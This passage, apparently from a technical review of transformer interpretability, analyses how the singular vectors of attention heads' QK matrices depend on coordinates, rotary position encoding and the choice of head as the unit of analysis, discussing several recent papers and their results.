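Its singular values are about 8.61 and 1.39, and its leading singular vector points along (1, 3.30). The dot product of a token with this vector is x_1 + 3.30 (x_2/2) in the halved coordinates, or x_1 + 1.65 x_2 in the original ones, so the leading direction has moved from (1, 1) to about (1, 1.65). For the tokens x = (1, 2) and y = (1, 1), the score is still 9, but the contributions of the two singular directions change from 9 and 0 to about 8.24 and 0.76.

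The ambiguity comes from the choice of coordinates for the residual stream, not from the gauge transformation M, which leaves B unchanged. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) describes the general problem for any hidden layer followed by a linear map. Multiplying the hidden vectors by any invertible matrix D can be undone in the next layer's weights. But the dot product of u and v becomes u^T D^T D v, so D^T D now determines lengths and angles.

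Cain inserted such matrices into two trained image classifiers and cancelled them in the final layer, so the predictions did not change. In the classifier for handwritten digits, the cosine similarity between two hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average, and one or two of each vector's ten nearest neighbours typically changed (a Jaccard index of 0.72). In the classifier for small photographs, Cain used a D that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, and about 37% of the images got a different nearest neighbour.

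### Whether normalisation settles the choice

Transformers allow fewer changes of coordinates than Cain's networks, because most of them normalise the residual vector before each head. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1) have the same length, √5. After halving the second coordinate, their lengths are about 1.41 and 2.06, so a step that divides each vector by its length now divides them by different numbers, and no fixed change to the weights can compensate. Only rotations, reflections and a common change of scale avoid this. Cain acknowledges that normalisation and residual connections may restrict the choice of coordinates. A common change of scale does not turn any singular vector. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) shows that the scale could even vary from layer to layer without changing the function, if the skip connections could rescale the stream.

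This is a good reason to prefer the ordinary dot product, but the learned gains remain a problem. After normalising, the model multiplies each coordinate by its own gain. A gain of 1/2 on the second coordinate reproduces the example, with [[2, 2], [2, 8]] as the QK matrix that acts after the gains and [[2, 1], [1, 2]] as the one that includes them. The singular vectors therefore depend on which matrix an interpreter decomposes. The split between gains and weights is also arbitrary, since halving a gain and doubling the matching columns of W_Q, W_K and W_V leaves the layer's output unchanged. Merging the gains into the weights first, as Franco and Crovella do, removes this ambiguity.

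Uneven activations are a harder problem to dismiss, because normalisation determines which coordinate changes preserve the model but does not make the residual vectors vary equally in all directions. Sanyal and colleagues accounted for this unevenness by rescoring the existing SVD terms. One can also use the activations to choose the directions themselves.

### An SVD weighted by the activations

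Let C_x be the covariance matrix of the attending tokens' residual vectors, and C_y that of the attended tokens'. After subtracting the averages, multiplying x by C_x^(-1/2) and y by C_y^(-1/2) gives vectors that vary equally in all directions. This is called whitening, and Cain proposes it as a standard choice of coordinates. The head's matrix in these coordinates is

C_x^(1/2) B C_y^(1/2)

and its SVD gives the weighted terms. If the second residual coordinate varies twice as much as the first and the two are uncorrelated, whitening halves the second relative to the first. The matrix for the running example is then [[2, 2], [2, 8]] again, up to an overall scale, so the leading direction is (2, 3.3).

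The weighted terms do not depend on M, nor do they depend on the original coordinates, because any change D alters the covariances in a way that cancels it. Their singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the product of the key and query covariances, a d_h × d_h matrix, so computing them does not require the large matrices. Keeping the first k terms minimises the average squared error in the scores over randomly paired tokens, whereas the ordinary SVD minimises the error in the entries of B. Only the average query needs a separate term, because it acts like a query bias.

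Weighting also helps with features that are not orthogonal. In the example with f = (1, 0) and h = (0.8, 0.6), the detector for each feature has zero dot product with the other feature. If the features' strengths are uncorrelated, so are the detectors' outputs, which makes the detectors orthogonal in whitened coordinates. The weighted SVD can then find both if their singular values differ. Multiplying each detector by C_x gives the direction of its feature. This works for up to d linearly independent features. In superposition, there are more features than dimensions, so no set of orthogonal detectors can match them all.

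However, the leading directions now depend on the text used to measure the covariances. A head could have different leading directions on computer code and on conversation, although its weights are the same. Features that tend to occur together are also a problem, because whitening removes the correlation between them.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applies a related calculation to a small transformer. It decomposes the table of scores between token embeddings instead of B alone, which amounts to weighting by the embeddings with every vocabulary item counted equally. The largest singular value is just over 7,440 and the second is just under 15, so a single pair of directions accounts for almost all of the table. No comparable result shows that a weighted SVD would make the heads of a large language model this simple.

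### Comparing both kinds of direction on the same heads

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* provides the closest existing comparison. It examines earlier components' outputs along one singular vector at a time to find the parts that cause a head to attend where it does. It removes the most influential parts until the attention weight falls below a threshold. Most of the resulting signals involved a single singular vector, and removing selected signals often affected the IOI task measurably while hardly changing the residual vector.

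A language model then wrote a description of each signal, and a judge model tested whether the description was a better fit for texts that strongly activated the signal than for random texts. The median accuracy was 0.70 in GPT-2 small, 0.65 in Pythia-160M and 0.60 in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 0.76 for sparse autoencoder features. By a statistical criterion, 63%, 50% and 31% of the signals in the three models were interpretable. Singular vectors therefore come fairly close to sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small, but less so in Gemma-2 2B, the largest model. The autoencoder figure comes from an earlier study, so the two kinds of direction were not compared on the same heads and texts. A good description also does not show that a direction is the one the head uses.

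*Talking Heads* (2024) intervenes more directly, though on what heads write rather than how they choose tokens. It replaced a head's output with a multiple of one singular vector and could control which name a later head suppressed. Random heads and other components did not have the same effect. The paper notes a known risk of such tests, the "subspace illusion", in which an edit changes behaviour through a route the model does not normally use.

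A decisive experiment would compare directions found by several methods on the same heads and texts, including the ordinary and weighted SVD, a sparse autoencoder, and random rotations of balanced factors. It would remove the same number of directions of each kind from the head's input, with changes of equal size, and measure how much attention and the model's answer change on texts not used to choose the directions. If single singular vectors did as well as the autoencoder's features, researchers could interpret that head without the autoencoder.

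Such a result could still reflect an overlapping code, so a second test should directly measure how well features align with singular vectors. Contrastive covariances find a property's directions in a head without taking the SVD of B. After converting these directions to the residual stream, one could test whether each lies closer to a single singular vector than expected by chance, and whether that vector stays inactive when the property is absent. If a property always used the same four singular vectors, and other properties used them too, the SVD would encode the head's features compactly, but individual singular vectors would not correspond to individual features.

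## What rotary position encoding does to the QK matrix

Researchers developed most of the methods above on GPT-2, whose heads use the same B at every distance. With rotary position encoding (RoPE), a head has a different matrix at each distance. If the attended token is D positions back, its score before the division by √d_h is x^T B(D) y, where

B(D) = W_Q^T R(D) W_K

### One matrix for each distance

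R(D) rotates each coordinate pair separately, and its block for pair i is

[[cos Dφ_i, sin Dφ_i], [−sin Dφ_i, cos Dφ_i]]

In the standard version, the frequencies are φ_i = 10,000^(−2(i−1)/d_h), with i running from 1 to d_h/2. The first pair turns by one radian per token, so it completes a full turn in just over six tokens. With d_h = 128, each pair turns about 13% more slowly than the one before, and the last needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn. Llama 3 replaces the 10,000 with 500,000, which slows every pair except the first. The original method pairs neighbouring coordinates, but *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) notes that Llama and Qwen2 pair each coordinate in the first half of the head with one in the second half. Anyone who splits a model's weights by pair has to check which pairing the model uses.

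Let q_i and q_i' be the two rows of W_Q that belong to pair i, written as columns, and k_i and k_i' the matching rows of W_K. Multiplying out the blocks gives

B(D) = Σ_i [cos(Dφ_i) C_i + sin(Dφ_i) Z_i]

where C_i = q_i k_i^T + q_i' k_i'^T and Z_i = q_i k_i'^T − q_i' k_i^T

Neither C_i nor Z_i depends on distance, and the gauge transformations that RoPE still allows leave both unchanged.

Suppose the running example, with W_Q the identity and W_K = diag(3, 1), is a single rotating pair. Then C = diag(3, 1) and Z = [[0, 1], [−3, 0]]. For x = (1, 2) and y = (1, 1), the score is

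5 cos(Dφ) − 5 sin(Dφ)

If φ = 1, the score falls from 5 at distance zero to −1.5 one token back and −6.6 two tokens back. If φ = 0.01, it is still 4.95 one token back and takes 100 tokens to reach −1.5.

### What an SVD of B(0) misses

At distance zero, every sine is zero and every cosine is one, so B(0) is the sum of the C_i. This is the ordinary product W_Q^T W_K, and it gives the exact score only when a token attends to itself. In the example with φ = 1, the matrix one token back is

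B(1) = [[1.62, 0.84], [−2.52, 0.54]]

For a token one position back, the matrix still has singular values 3 and 1, and its right singular vectors are still the coordinate axes. But the left singular vector for 3 changes from (1, 0) to (0.54, −0.84). Judging by B(0), the head seems to match the two tokens' first coordinates. One token back, it mostly matches the attended token's first coordinate with the attending token's second, with the opposite sign.

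In a head with several pairs, the singular vectors of B(0) usually mix pairs that turn at different speeds. Suppose that u produces the query (1, 0, 1, 0), that v produces the key (1, 0, 1, 0), and that the two pairs turn by 1 and 0.01 radians per token. Then

u^T B(D) v = cos D + cos(0.01 D)

This is 2 at distance zero, about 0.01 three tokens back and 1.96 six tokens back. If u and v are singular vectors of B(0), the SVD gives one rule of strength 2.

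The SVD of B(0) correctly identifies the head's subspaces. R(D) is invertible, so B(D) has the same row space and column space at every distance, and distance changes only the matching between directions in the two spaces. O'Desky's count of positive and negative eigenvalues also holds at every distance.

The sine terms are absent from B(0), but a head may depend on them. They account for the whole difference between the score of a token D positions back and the score the same token would get D positions ahead. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, removed the Z_i from one head at a time in three models and measured the loss on an induction task. In each model, the largest increase came from a head with one of the two highest scores for attending to the previous token. Removing the Z_i from that head raised the loss from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410m, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B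 and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama-3-8B. For at least 92% of heads, the loss changed by less than 0.01. Removing the Z_i changes neither B(0) nor its SVD.

The same problem affects the split into symmetric and antisymmetric parts. Li trained small two-layer models with a penalty that made B(0) almost exactly symmetric. The previous-token heads in these models had the same positional pattern as those in unpenalised models, because the sine terms still distinguished the two directions. A symmetric B(0) is therefore no evidence that a RoPE head ignores order. When Li suppressed the sine terms during training, the models still learned the task using only cosines and the causal mask, but took about 1.4 times as long. So a trained head can depend on its sine terms even though the task does not require them.

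### Decomposing by pair, on average or at one distance

Splitting B(D) by coordinate pair is exact at every distance. Li combines each pair of query rows into one complex vector and does the same for the key rows. The pair's contribution then becomes a complex matrix of rank one, whose real part is C_i and whose imaginary part is Z_i, up to sign. The two complex vectors are unique up to a single complex scale factor, so no SVD is needed to choose between factorisations. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas et al., 2025) uses the split by coordinate pair to treat each pair as a small head of its own.

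The drawback is that a pair need not correspond to a feature. The slowest pairs turn so little that there is little reason for a feature to stay within one of them. With d_h = 128 and a base of 500,000, the eight slowest pairs each turn by less than 0.1 radians over 8,192 tokens. It would make sense to add up the C_i of such pairs and take one SVD of the sum, while treating the faster pairs separately.

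Averaging B(D) over distances gives a single matrix, but the fast pairs cancel out. Over distances 0 to 99, the average of cos(Dφ) is about 0 for φ = 1 and 0.998 for φ = 0.001. The averaged matrix suits a head that matches content across long stretches of text, but it loses most of what a previous-token head does. Weighting each distance by how often the head attends to it would keep more of this, but the result would then depend on the text.

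Analysing one distance at a time works well for heads that always attend the same number of tokens back. For a previous-token head, the SVD of B(1) is the natural choice. But an induction head's target may be at any distance, so this approach would require comparing hundreds of decompositions.

Much interpretability work still uses B(0) as an approximation, as Sanyal and colleagues do. Franco and colleagues give some support for this in a version of their toy model with RoPE. The singular vectors of B(0) still aligned with features whose effect did not depend on position, and also with the pair of features whose effect did. The network had learned to represent the position-independent features in slow pairs, where R(D) stays close to the identity.

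*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* claims that, if the weights have full rank, one can always construct a single QK matrix that gives a head's correct attention even with RoPE. This requires changing the residual vectors to include the rotation, because the same x and y get different scores at different distances. When W_K has full rank, each y at position n has a counterpart y' for which W_K y' equals the rotated key, and likewise for x. B(0) then gives the exact score for x' and y'. However, each singular vector reads a different direction of the original residual stream at each position.

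Lee and colleagues write the score without a rotation, although both of their language models use RoPE. If they compute their contrastive covariance ΔC from queries and keys before the rotation, its trace is no longer the average effect of a match on the score. If they compute it after the rotation, a single feature can point in different directions at different positions, which could change its estimated rank. Their interventions did shift attention as predicted, so the problem may be small for the heads they chose.

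### Which frequencies heads use for position and content

B(0) is a better approximation for a head that relies on slow pairs. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues measured how much Gemma 7B uses each pair by the average length of that pair's part of the queries and keys. The slowest pairs had the largest averages in every layer, though the first and last layers also made some use of fast pairs.

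The heads that relied on the fastest pairs attended by position. One attended to the current token and another to the token before it, whatever the words were. Barbero and colleagues explain how a previous-token head can work. If all keys equal the same vector k, and every query is k turned back by one step, the score is

Σ_i |k_i|² cos((D − 1) φ_i)

where k_i is here the part of k in pair i. The score is highest at D = 1. At D = 0 or 2, a pair with φ = 1 contributes only 54% of its maximum, while one with φ = 1/10,000 contributes almost all of it. Only the fast pairs can separate neighbouring tokens sharply.

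The slow pairs, by contrast, can match content at almost any distance, but even they drift out of alignment in a long enough text. Barbero and colleagues therefore trained two-billion-parameter models in which the slowest quarter of the pairs did not rotate. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell slightly, from 4.463 to 4.441, and on a second dataset it hardly changed (6.443 and 6.442). Removing all rotation raised the Wikipedia figure to 4.859. The small gain suggests that a model can do without the slowest rotations, though it is not strong evidence of a better design. A single QK matrix would exactly describe the unrotated coordinates' contribution to the attention score at every distance.

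Urrutia and colleagues tested the division between position and content by swapping blocks of a prompt. Attention that stays at the same positions after a swap depends on position, while attention that moves with the words depends on content. In Gemma 2 2B, on prompts that paired 256 names with colours, slow pairs acted on content and moderately fast pairs acted on position, while the fastest pairs often gave nearly uniform attention. This need not contradict the Gemma 7B findings, because most heads may barely use their fastest pairs, and a pair with very short queries and keys gives every token almost the same score.

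They also trained one-head models with a single rotation frequency. Models with slow rotation could not retrieve the symbol at a given position, and models with fast rotation could not retrieve the entry that matched a given symbol. This is causal evidence that frequency limits what a head can do, at least when the head has only one frequency.

Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, object to assigning position to fast pairs and content to slow ones, because a slow pair still changes the score with distance, only more gradually. They propose that training selects frequencies to match the range of distances over which the text contains useful information. In an artificial task, a small network had to predict the token 16 positions back in noisy sequences made of constant blocks. As the block length increased from 32 to 2,048 tokens, the typical frequency in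 the network's second layer fell roughly as 3.02 divided by the block length, close to the predicted numerator of π. The theory partly assumes this result, because it excludes any frequency that turns by more than half a circle over the relevant range and then shows that the fastest remaining one is best. The experiment is better evidence, because the target was always 16 positions back and only the structure of the data changed.

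Wu and colleagues measure a pair's use by averaging (x^T C_i y)² + (x^T Z_i y)², which equals the product of the squared lengths of the query part and the key part. This product is gauge-invariant, unlike the separate lengths in the Gemma 7B study. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, use was almost uniform across frequencies before training and concentrated on slow pairs afterwards. The results were similar on general instructions and maths problems, which suggests that the weights largely determine which frequencies a head uses.

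Some newer designs let training adjust the frequencies. *LeRoPE* (2026) learns one number per pair, 32 in total for each of its models, and *AdaRoPE* (2026) sets frequencies separately for each head. For these models, an interpreter has to read the φ_i from the trained weights before computing B(D).

### Measuring a head's dependence on distance from its weights

In *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, Miguel Bento proposes a single number for how much RoPE can affect a head:

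ρ = average of |B(D) − B(0)|² / |B(0)|² over D = 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Each distance is twice the previous one, up to the model's context length, because RoPE's frequencies are also spaced by a constant ratio. In the single-pair example, the ratio at distance D is 2 − 2 cos(Dφ). Its average over distances 1, 2 and 4 is 2.35 for φ = 1 and 0.000007 for φ = 0.001. ρ is gauge-invariant because B(D) and B(0) are, and multiplying either weight matrix by a constant does not change ρ either.

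Bento proves that if ρ = 0, B(D) equals B(0) at every distance in the average, so the head gives any pair of tokens the same score at those distances as at distance 0. The terms in the average are squares divided by a positive number, so the average is zero only if every term is. This can never happen exactly if W_Q and W_K have full rank, because B(1) = B(0) would require R(1) to be the identity, and R(1) rotates every pair of coordinates by a non-zero angle. The result is therefore a limiting case for ordinary heads. A small ρ does not guarantee a small effect on every pair of tokens, because when x^T B(0) y is close to zero, even a slight change in the matrix can dominate the score.

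Bento compared ρ with how strongly each head performed induction on repeated random sequences, in four models without query or key biases. A Spearman correlation of −1 would mean that the two measures rank the heads in exactly opposite orders. The last column gives the share of heads, counting up from the lowest ρ, needed to include all ten of the strongest induction heads.

| Model | Spearman correlation | Top ten induction heads within |
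|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

It makes sense that induction heads would have low ρ, since they match content and leave the positional step to an earlier head. But Bento's conclusion that low ρ is necessary for induction goes beyond the evidence. The correlations do not establish a value of ρ above which induction fails, and in Mistral-7B the 30% of heads with the lowest ρ includes about 300 heads. Depth could also explain part of the association. Barbero and colleagues found more use of fast pairs in the first and last layers of Gemma 7B, so if induction heads are mostly in the middle layers, their depth alone would tend to give them low ρ. Comparing heads within the same layer would help separate the two explanations. A more direct test would be to increase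 ρ in a working induction head and check whether it stops working.

Bento describes ρ as a measure of a head's capacity to use position, not of its actual use, because a head with high ρ may still ignore position on a given text. Like the ordinary SVD, ρ counts all directions of the residual stream equally. It also responds to score shifts that the softmax cancels. For example, if a component shared by all tokens doubled |B(0)|² through the slow pairs, ρ would roughly halve, but attention would change little. Bento does not measure how large such components are.

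Bento also tried using ρ to decide which heads to modify when extending a model's context. YaRN slows many of RoPE's rotations so that a model can process longer texts. Bento applied it to Mistral-7B with an extension factor of four, either in all heads or only in the half with the highest ρ, and compared perplexity, where lower is better.

| Heads modified | Perplexity, 512 tokens | Perplexity, 4,096 tokens |
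|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63 | 5.44 |
| All | 19.37 | 162.96 |
| Half with highest ρ | 12.92 | 130.34 |

Mistral-7B already handles both lengths, so the test measures how much damage YaRN does, not whether the model can read longer texts. Bento attributes the high perplexities at 4,096 tokens to evaluation near the context limit, but the unmodified model reached a perplexity of 5.44 at the same length. Modifying only half of the heads would probably do less damage whichever half was chosen. To show that ρ picks out the right heads, the experiment would need to compare them with a random half and with the half with the lowest ρ.

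## Whether a single head is the right unit to factorise

Almost every method so far takes one head, computes its B and looks for structure inside it. This assumes that each head performs one computation by itself. But even a perfect factorisation of B may describe only part of a computation shared by several heads, or a mixture of unrelated computations performed by one head.

### Evidence that heads share work

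The IOI task gives evidence both for and against treating a single head as the unit. *HydraHead* (2026) cites it as evidence that heads are meaningful units, because the 26 heads involved fall into seven classes with distinct roles. But on average, nearly four heads share each role.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call such sharing "attention superposition", by analogy with feature superposition. They point to "successor heads", which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2" but also help with acronyms and copying. They also cite a study that failed to interpret more than 90% of the heads in GPT-2, and a toy model in which two heads carry out five known attention tasks.

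In the 2025 progress report *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested the idea in an 18-layer language model. They trained a network to predict an attention layer's output from 100,000 learned features, each of which moves between tokens according to its own weighted combination of the heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the network needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features looked less coherent. A network restricted in this way should do somewhat worse even if heads work separately, and they describe the result as only moderate evidence for superposition.

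### One set of subcomponents for all the heads in a layer

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights without regard to the boundaries between heads. They stack the query matrices of a layer's heads into one large matrix and write it as a sum of rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents. Each query subcomponent reads one direction r_i from the residual stream and adds a multiple of a short vector q_i^h to the query of each head h. Key subcomponents work in the same way, with directions s_j and short vectors k_j^h. Apart from small leftover matrices, head h then has

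W_Q^h = Σ_i q_i^h r_i^T and W_K^h = Σ_j k_j^h s_j^T

Multiplying the two sums gives the head's QK matrix:

B_h = Σ_i Σ_j (q_i^h · k_j^h) r_i s_j^T

All the heads in a layer therefore share the same directions r_i and s_j. The heads differ only in the numbers q_i^h · k_j^h. For each head, these numbers form a table with one row per query subcomponent and one column per key subcomponent. The directions need not be orthogonal, and there can be more of them than dimensions, so the method can represent features in superposition.

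Many different sums of subcomponents give the same matrix, and training selects one by testing which subcomponents the model needs for each token. A second network predicts how important each subcomponent is for each token, from 0 to 1. The procedure multiplies every subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1, and penalises any change in the model's predictions. It chooses some of these numbers at random and optimises others to change the predictions as much as possible. An unimportant subcomponent must therefore be removable, fully or partly, in any combination with other unimportant ones. Further penalties limit the number of important subcomponents and the number of tokens on which each one is important.

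Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, six heads per layer, a head dimension of 128 and RoPE. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed, about 10,000 were ever important, and an average of 205 were in use at each token. Their study of attention concentrates on the second layer, which they call layer 1. That layer uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents. If the leftovers and unused subcomponents don't matter, each head's QK matrix reduces to a table of 15 × 48 = 720 numbers and has rank at most 15, although the head dimension would allow 128. This layer also has the fewest active subcomponents, with 848, while the others have between 1,943 and 3,709 each.

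The decomposition is far from exact. The original model has a loss of 2.71, and all the subcomponents together, without the leftovers, reach 2.72. Weighting each subcomponent by its importance raises the loss to 2.99, which the original model reached after 9.4% of its training compute. Optimising the removals for longer can also do serious damage. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160, so some combinations of the subcomponents marked unimportant are not safe to remove.

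### Measuring how two subcomponents interact

With RoPE, the interaction between a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent depends on distance. Bushnaq and colleagues define its static strength, for tokens D positions apart, as

± |r_i| |s_j| (q_i^h)^T R(D) k_j^h

The lengths of r_i and s_j put all subcomponents on the same scale. The sign depends on whether r_i · x and s_j · y are usually positive or negative where the subcomponents matter, so a positive strength means that the pair usually raises attention. Apart from this sign, the measure requires no text. The data-dependent strength uses the actual tokens instead:

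(r_i · x) (q_i^h)^T R(D) k_j^h (s_j · y)

These terms add up to the head's attention score before the division by √d_h, again ignoring the leftovers.

To compare heads, Bushnaq and colleagues subtract the mean of each head's static strengths and divide by their standard deviation. They argue that differences in scale between heads are irrelevant because each head has its own softmax. This is not quite right, because multiplying all of a head's scores by ten makes its attention much more concentrated. After standardisation, a head whose interactions are too weak to affect attention can look like one whose interactions determine it.

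### What a gauge transformation changes in a subcomponent

A gauge transformation uses a separate matrix M_h for each head. It changes q_i^h to M_h^(-T) q_i^h and k_j^h to M_h k_j^h, but does not affect r_i or s_j. The products q_i^h · k_j^h stay the same, and so do their rotated versions if M_h is a transformation that RoPE allows. Both interaction measures are therefore gauge-invariant.

The lengths of the short vectors depend on the choice of gauge. Suppose a query subcomponent has length 1 in each of two heads. Multiplying the first head's queries by 10 and dividing its keys by 10 leaves both heads' behaviour unchanged, but puts 99% of the subcomponent's squared length in the first head. Bushnaq and colleagues plot these lengths as preliminary evidence that subcomponents span several heads. A non-zero vector stays non-zero under any M_h, so the plot can show that a subcomponent is present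 in a head, but not how much of it is there. A better measure would be the size of the subcomponent's contribution to B_h, which at distance zero is |r_i| |(W_K^h)^T q_i^h|. The changes to the keys and the query vector cancel in this product.

The training procedure is almost gauge-invariant. If we apply M_h to the model and to its subcomponents, removing any combination of subcomponents has the same effect as before. Only the penalty on the size of the leftover matrices changes. A good decomposition of one version of the model is therefore also a good decomposition of an equivalent version, as long as the leftovers are small.

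However, W_Q alone does not determine the directions r_i. For example,

q_1 r_1^T + q_2 r_2^T = ½ (q_1 + q_2)(r_1 + r_2)^T + ½ (q_1 − q_2)(r_1 − r_2)^T

The two sides are the same matrix but use different directions. The choice between them depends on tests of what the model can do without, and therefore on the text used in those tests. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number of active ones stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas larger sparse autoencoders tend to split their features. This is encouraging, but it does not by itself show that the directions are stable.

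### Three attention behaviours in one layer

The first behaviour is attention to the previous token. Head 1 of layer 1 directs about 60% of its attention there, and most other heads in the layer direct a smaller share. One query subcomponent, important on 96.7% of tokens, and one key subcomponent, important on 99.8%, interact strongly at short distances in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. The heads' OV matrices read from subspaces that overlap about as much as random subspaces do, or slightly less. The heads therefore seem to attend to similar positions but read different information from them.

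The second behaviour is attention to earlier punctuation, brackets and line breaks. It involves the same query subcomponent and a key subcomponent that is important on 16% of tokens. Heads differ in how far back they attend to these tokens. Heads 0 and 5 attend a few positions back, and head 4 attends much further back.

The third is more specific. A query subcomponent that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" interacts with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and another for "there", "here" and "it". Together they detect phrases such as "there is" and "it seems", though they sometimes link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The interaction is strongest in head 3, much weaker in head 5 and almost absent elsewhere.

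The most specific of the three behaviours is also the closest to belonging to a single head. The widely shared ones depend on a query subcomponent that is nearly always active, and this kind of sharing may be little evidence of cooperation. If a direction has about the same strength in every token, any head can use it to produce a score that depends only on distance, as in the previous-token construction of Barbero and colleagues. Six heads with unrelated functions could all use this direction because each needs its scores to depend partly on distance. The removal experiment shows that the heads depend on the same subcomponent, but it doesn't show that they carry out one computation together.

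### Independent factors, shared attention circuits

In a language model, nobody knows in advance what the separate computations are, so an uninterpretable head may be part of a shared circuit or a sign of a poor decomposition. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at ICML 2026, avoids this problem by training transformers on artificial sequences generated by several independent hidden factors. To predict the next token, the model has to update its estimate of each factor separately, and the correct updates are known from theory.

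The factors lie in orthogonal subspaces of the model's residual stream. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) predicts this arrangement and tests it by measuring how much the subspaces overlap and whether their dimensions add up. The ICML study finds that the attention heads need not divide up the factors in the same way. Some heads specialise in one factor, some combine to update a single factor, and some contribute to several.

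A small example shows why this is possible. Suppose that the update for factor 1 must weight two earlier tokens by 0.5 and 0.5, and the update for factor 2 by 0.7 and 0.3. Two specialised heads could have exactly these attention weights. But two heads with weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) would do equally well if their OV matrices scaled the factors as follows:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Combined weights |
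|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Factor 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | (0.7, 0.3) |

Neither head's attention pattern matches the pattern required to update either factor, so factorising the heads' QK matrices would not reveal the two updates. To recover the combined weights, the study defines "effective subspace attention", which combines the attention patterns with what the OV matrices pass to each subspace.

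The arrangement a model learns depends on the number of heads, the data's statistics and the course of training. The study shows that independent representations do not guarantee independent heads, but because it used artificial sequences, it cannot show how common sharing between heads is in language models.

### Replacing a few heads with many simple ones

If heads are mixtures, one could train a new layer with many more heads to imitate the old one, in the hope that each new head would do a single job. Jermyn and colleagues tried this with a penalty on complicated heads. Writing |·|_* for the nuclear norm, each new head costs

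(|QK matrix|_* × |OV matrix|_*)^β, with β between 1/2 and 1

When β is between 1/2 and 1, the penalty is lower if unrelated rules are in separate heads and an induction head is kept whole. Consider two unrelated rules of the form "if the current token is A and an earlier one is B, predict C", and suppose that each needs one singular value of 1 in each matrix. A single head that implements both has a penalty of 4^β, while two separate heads have a total penalty of 2, which is lower when β is greater than 1/2. Now consider an induction head that needs N such singular values to match tokens and M to copy them. One head has a penalty of (NM)^β. Splitting the copying among M heads would require each to repeat the whole matching operation, for a total penalty of M N^β, which is higher when β is less than 1.

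In practice, some of the new heads implemented recognisable rules and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues suspect their training setup was at fault, but they could not fix it and turned to simpler experiments. They still think the approach could work, though not easily.

He and colleagues made more progress with low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). Each Lorsa head reads one direction from the attended tokens and writes one direction, and only the most active heads contribute at each token. In each layer of Pythia-160M, they replaced the 12 heads with about 6,000, of which 64 are active at a time. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the 32 heads with about 32,000, of which 128 are active at a time.

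Some of these heads are very specific. For the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in Llama carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and only 36 meets all three conditions. In Pythia, a Lorsa head that performs induction for the word "you" corresponds almost equally to two of the original heads. In automatic tests of how well one can describe what activates them, Lorsa heads scored higher than sparse autoencoder features in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3 and about the same in 15.

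Lorsa simplifies the OV side much more than the QK side. Performance dropped noticeably when He and colleagues reduced the dimension of the queries and keys, so they kept it at its original size. To limit the number of parameters, they made groups of 64 heads in Pythia and 128 in Llama share the same query and key weights. Each Lorsa layer for Pythia therefore has about 500 times as many heads as the original layer but only eight times as many QK matrices, 96 instead of 12. Each of these matrices is still as hard to interpret as an ordinary head's B. Lorsa is also trained only to reproduce the layer's output. Its QK matrices therefore need not be parts of the original ones or add up to them, unlike Bushnaq and colleagues' subcomponents, which sum to the model's own matrices.

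He et al. estimate that about 25% of Lorsa heads correspond to several original heads. On that estimate, most do not, so the original heads are a reasonable starting point, though not always the right unit.

### What the model's function determines about each head

The best theoretical argument for using heads as the unit is that the softmax acts on each head's scores separately. A change of coordinates that mixed the queries and keys of two heads could preserve the sum of their scores but would generally change both heads' attention weights. The gauge group therefore has a separate M for each head, and every head has its own well-defined B. Under the conditions of Wang and Wang's theorem, a layer's function determines the B matrices up to the order of the heads. There is no comparable theorem for the subcomponents of Bushnaq and colleagues.

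The theorem is compatible with the shared circuits above because it is about all possible inputs. The two pairs of heads in the example agree on one text but have different QK matrices, so their outputs would differ on some other input. Training only requires a model to do well on the training text, and many different sets of heads may do so. The trained model has definite QK matrices, but the way they split the computation among heads may be accidental.

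Retraining experiments suggest that this happens to some extent. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compares models trained from different random initialisations and finds that heads in the middle layers are the least consistent, while the residual stream is comparatively stable. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analyse a simplified theoretical model in which heads start unspecialised and then align one after another with different signals in the data. They note that many heads in real models stay redundant.

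### Comparing heads without choosing a gauge

To see whether two heads are redundant, one can compare their QK matrices. The usual inner product of two matrices, the sum of the products of their matching entries, equals tr(B_1^T B_2). There is no need to form the large matrices, because a trace stays the same when one moves the last factor of a product to the front:

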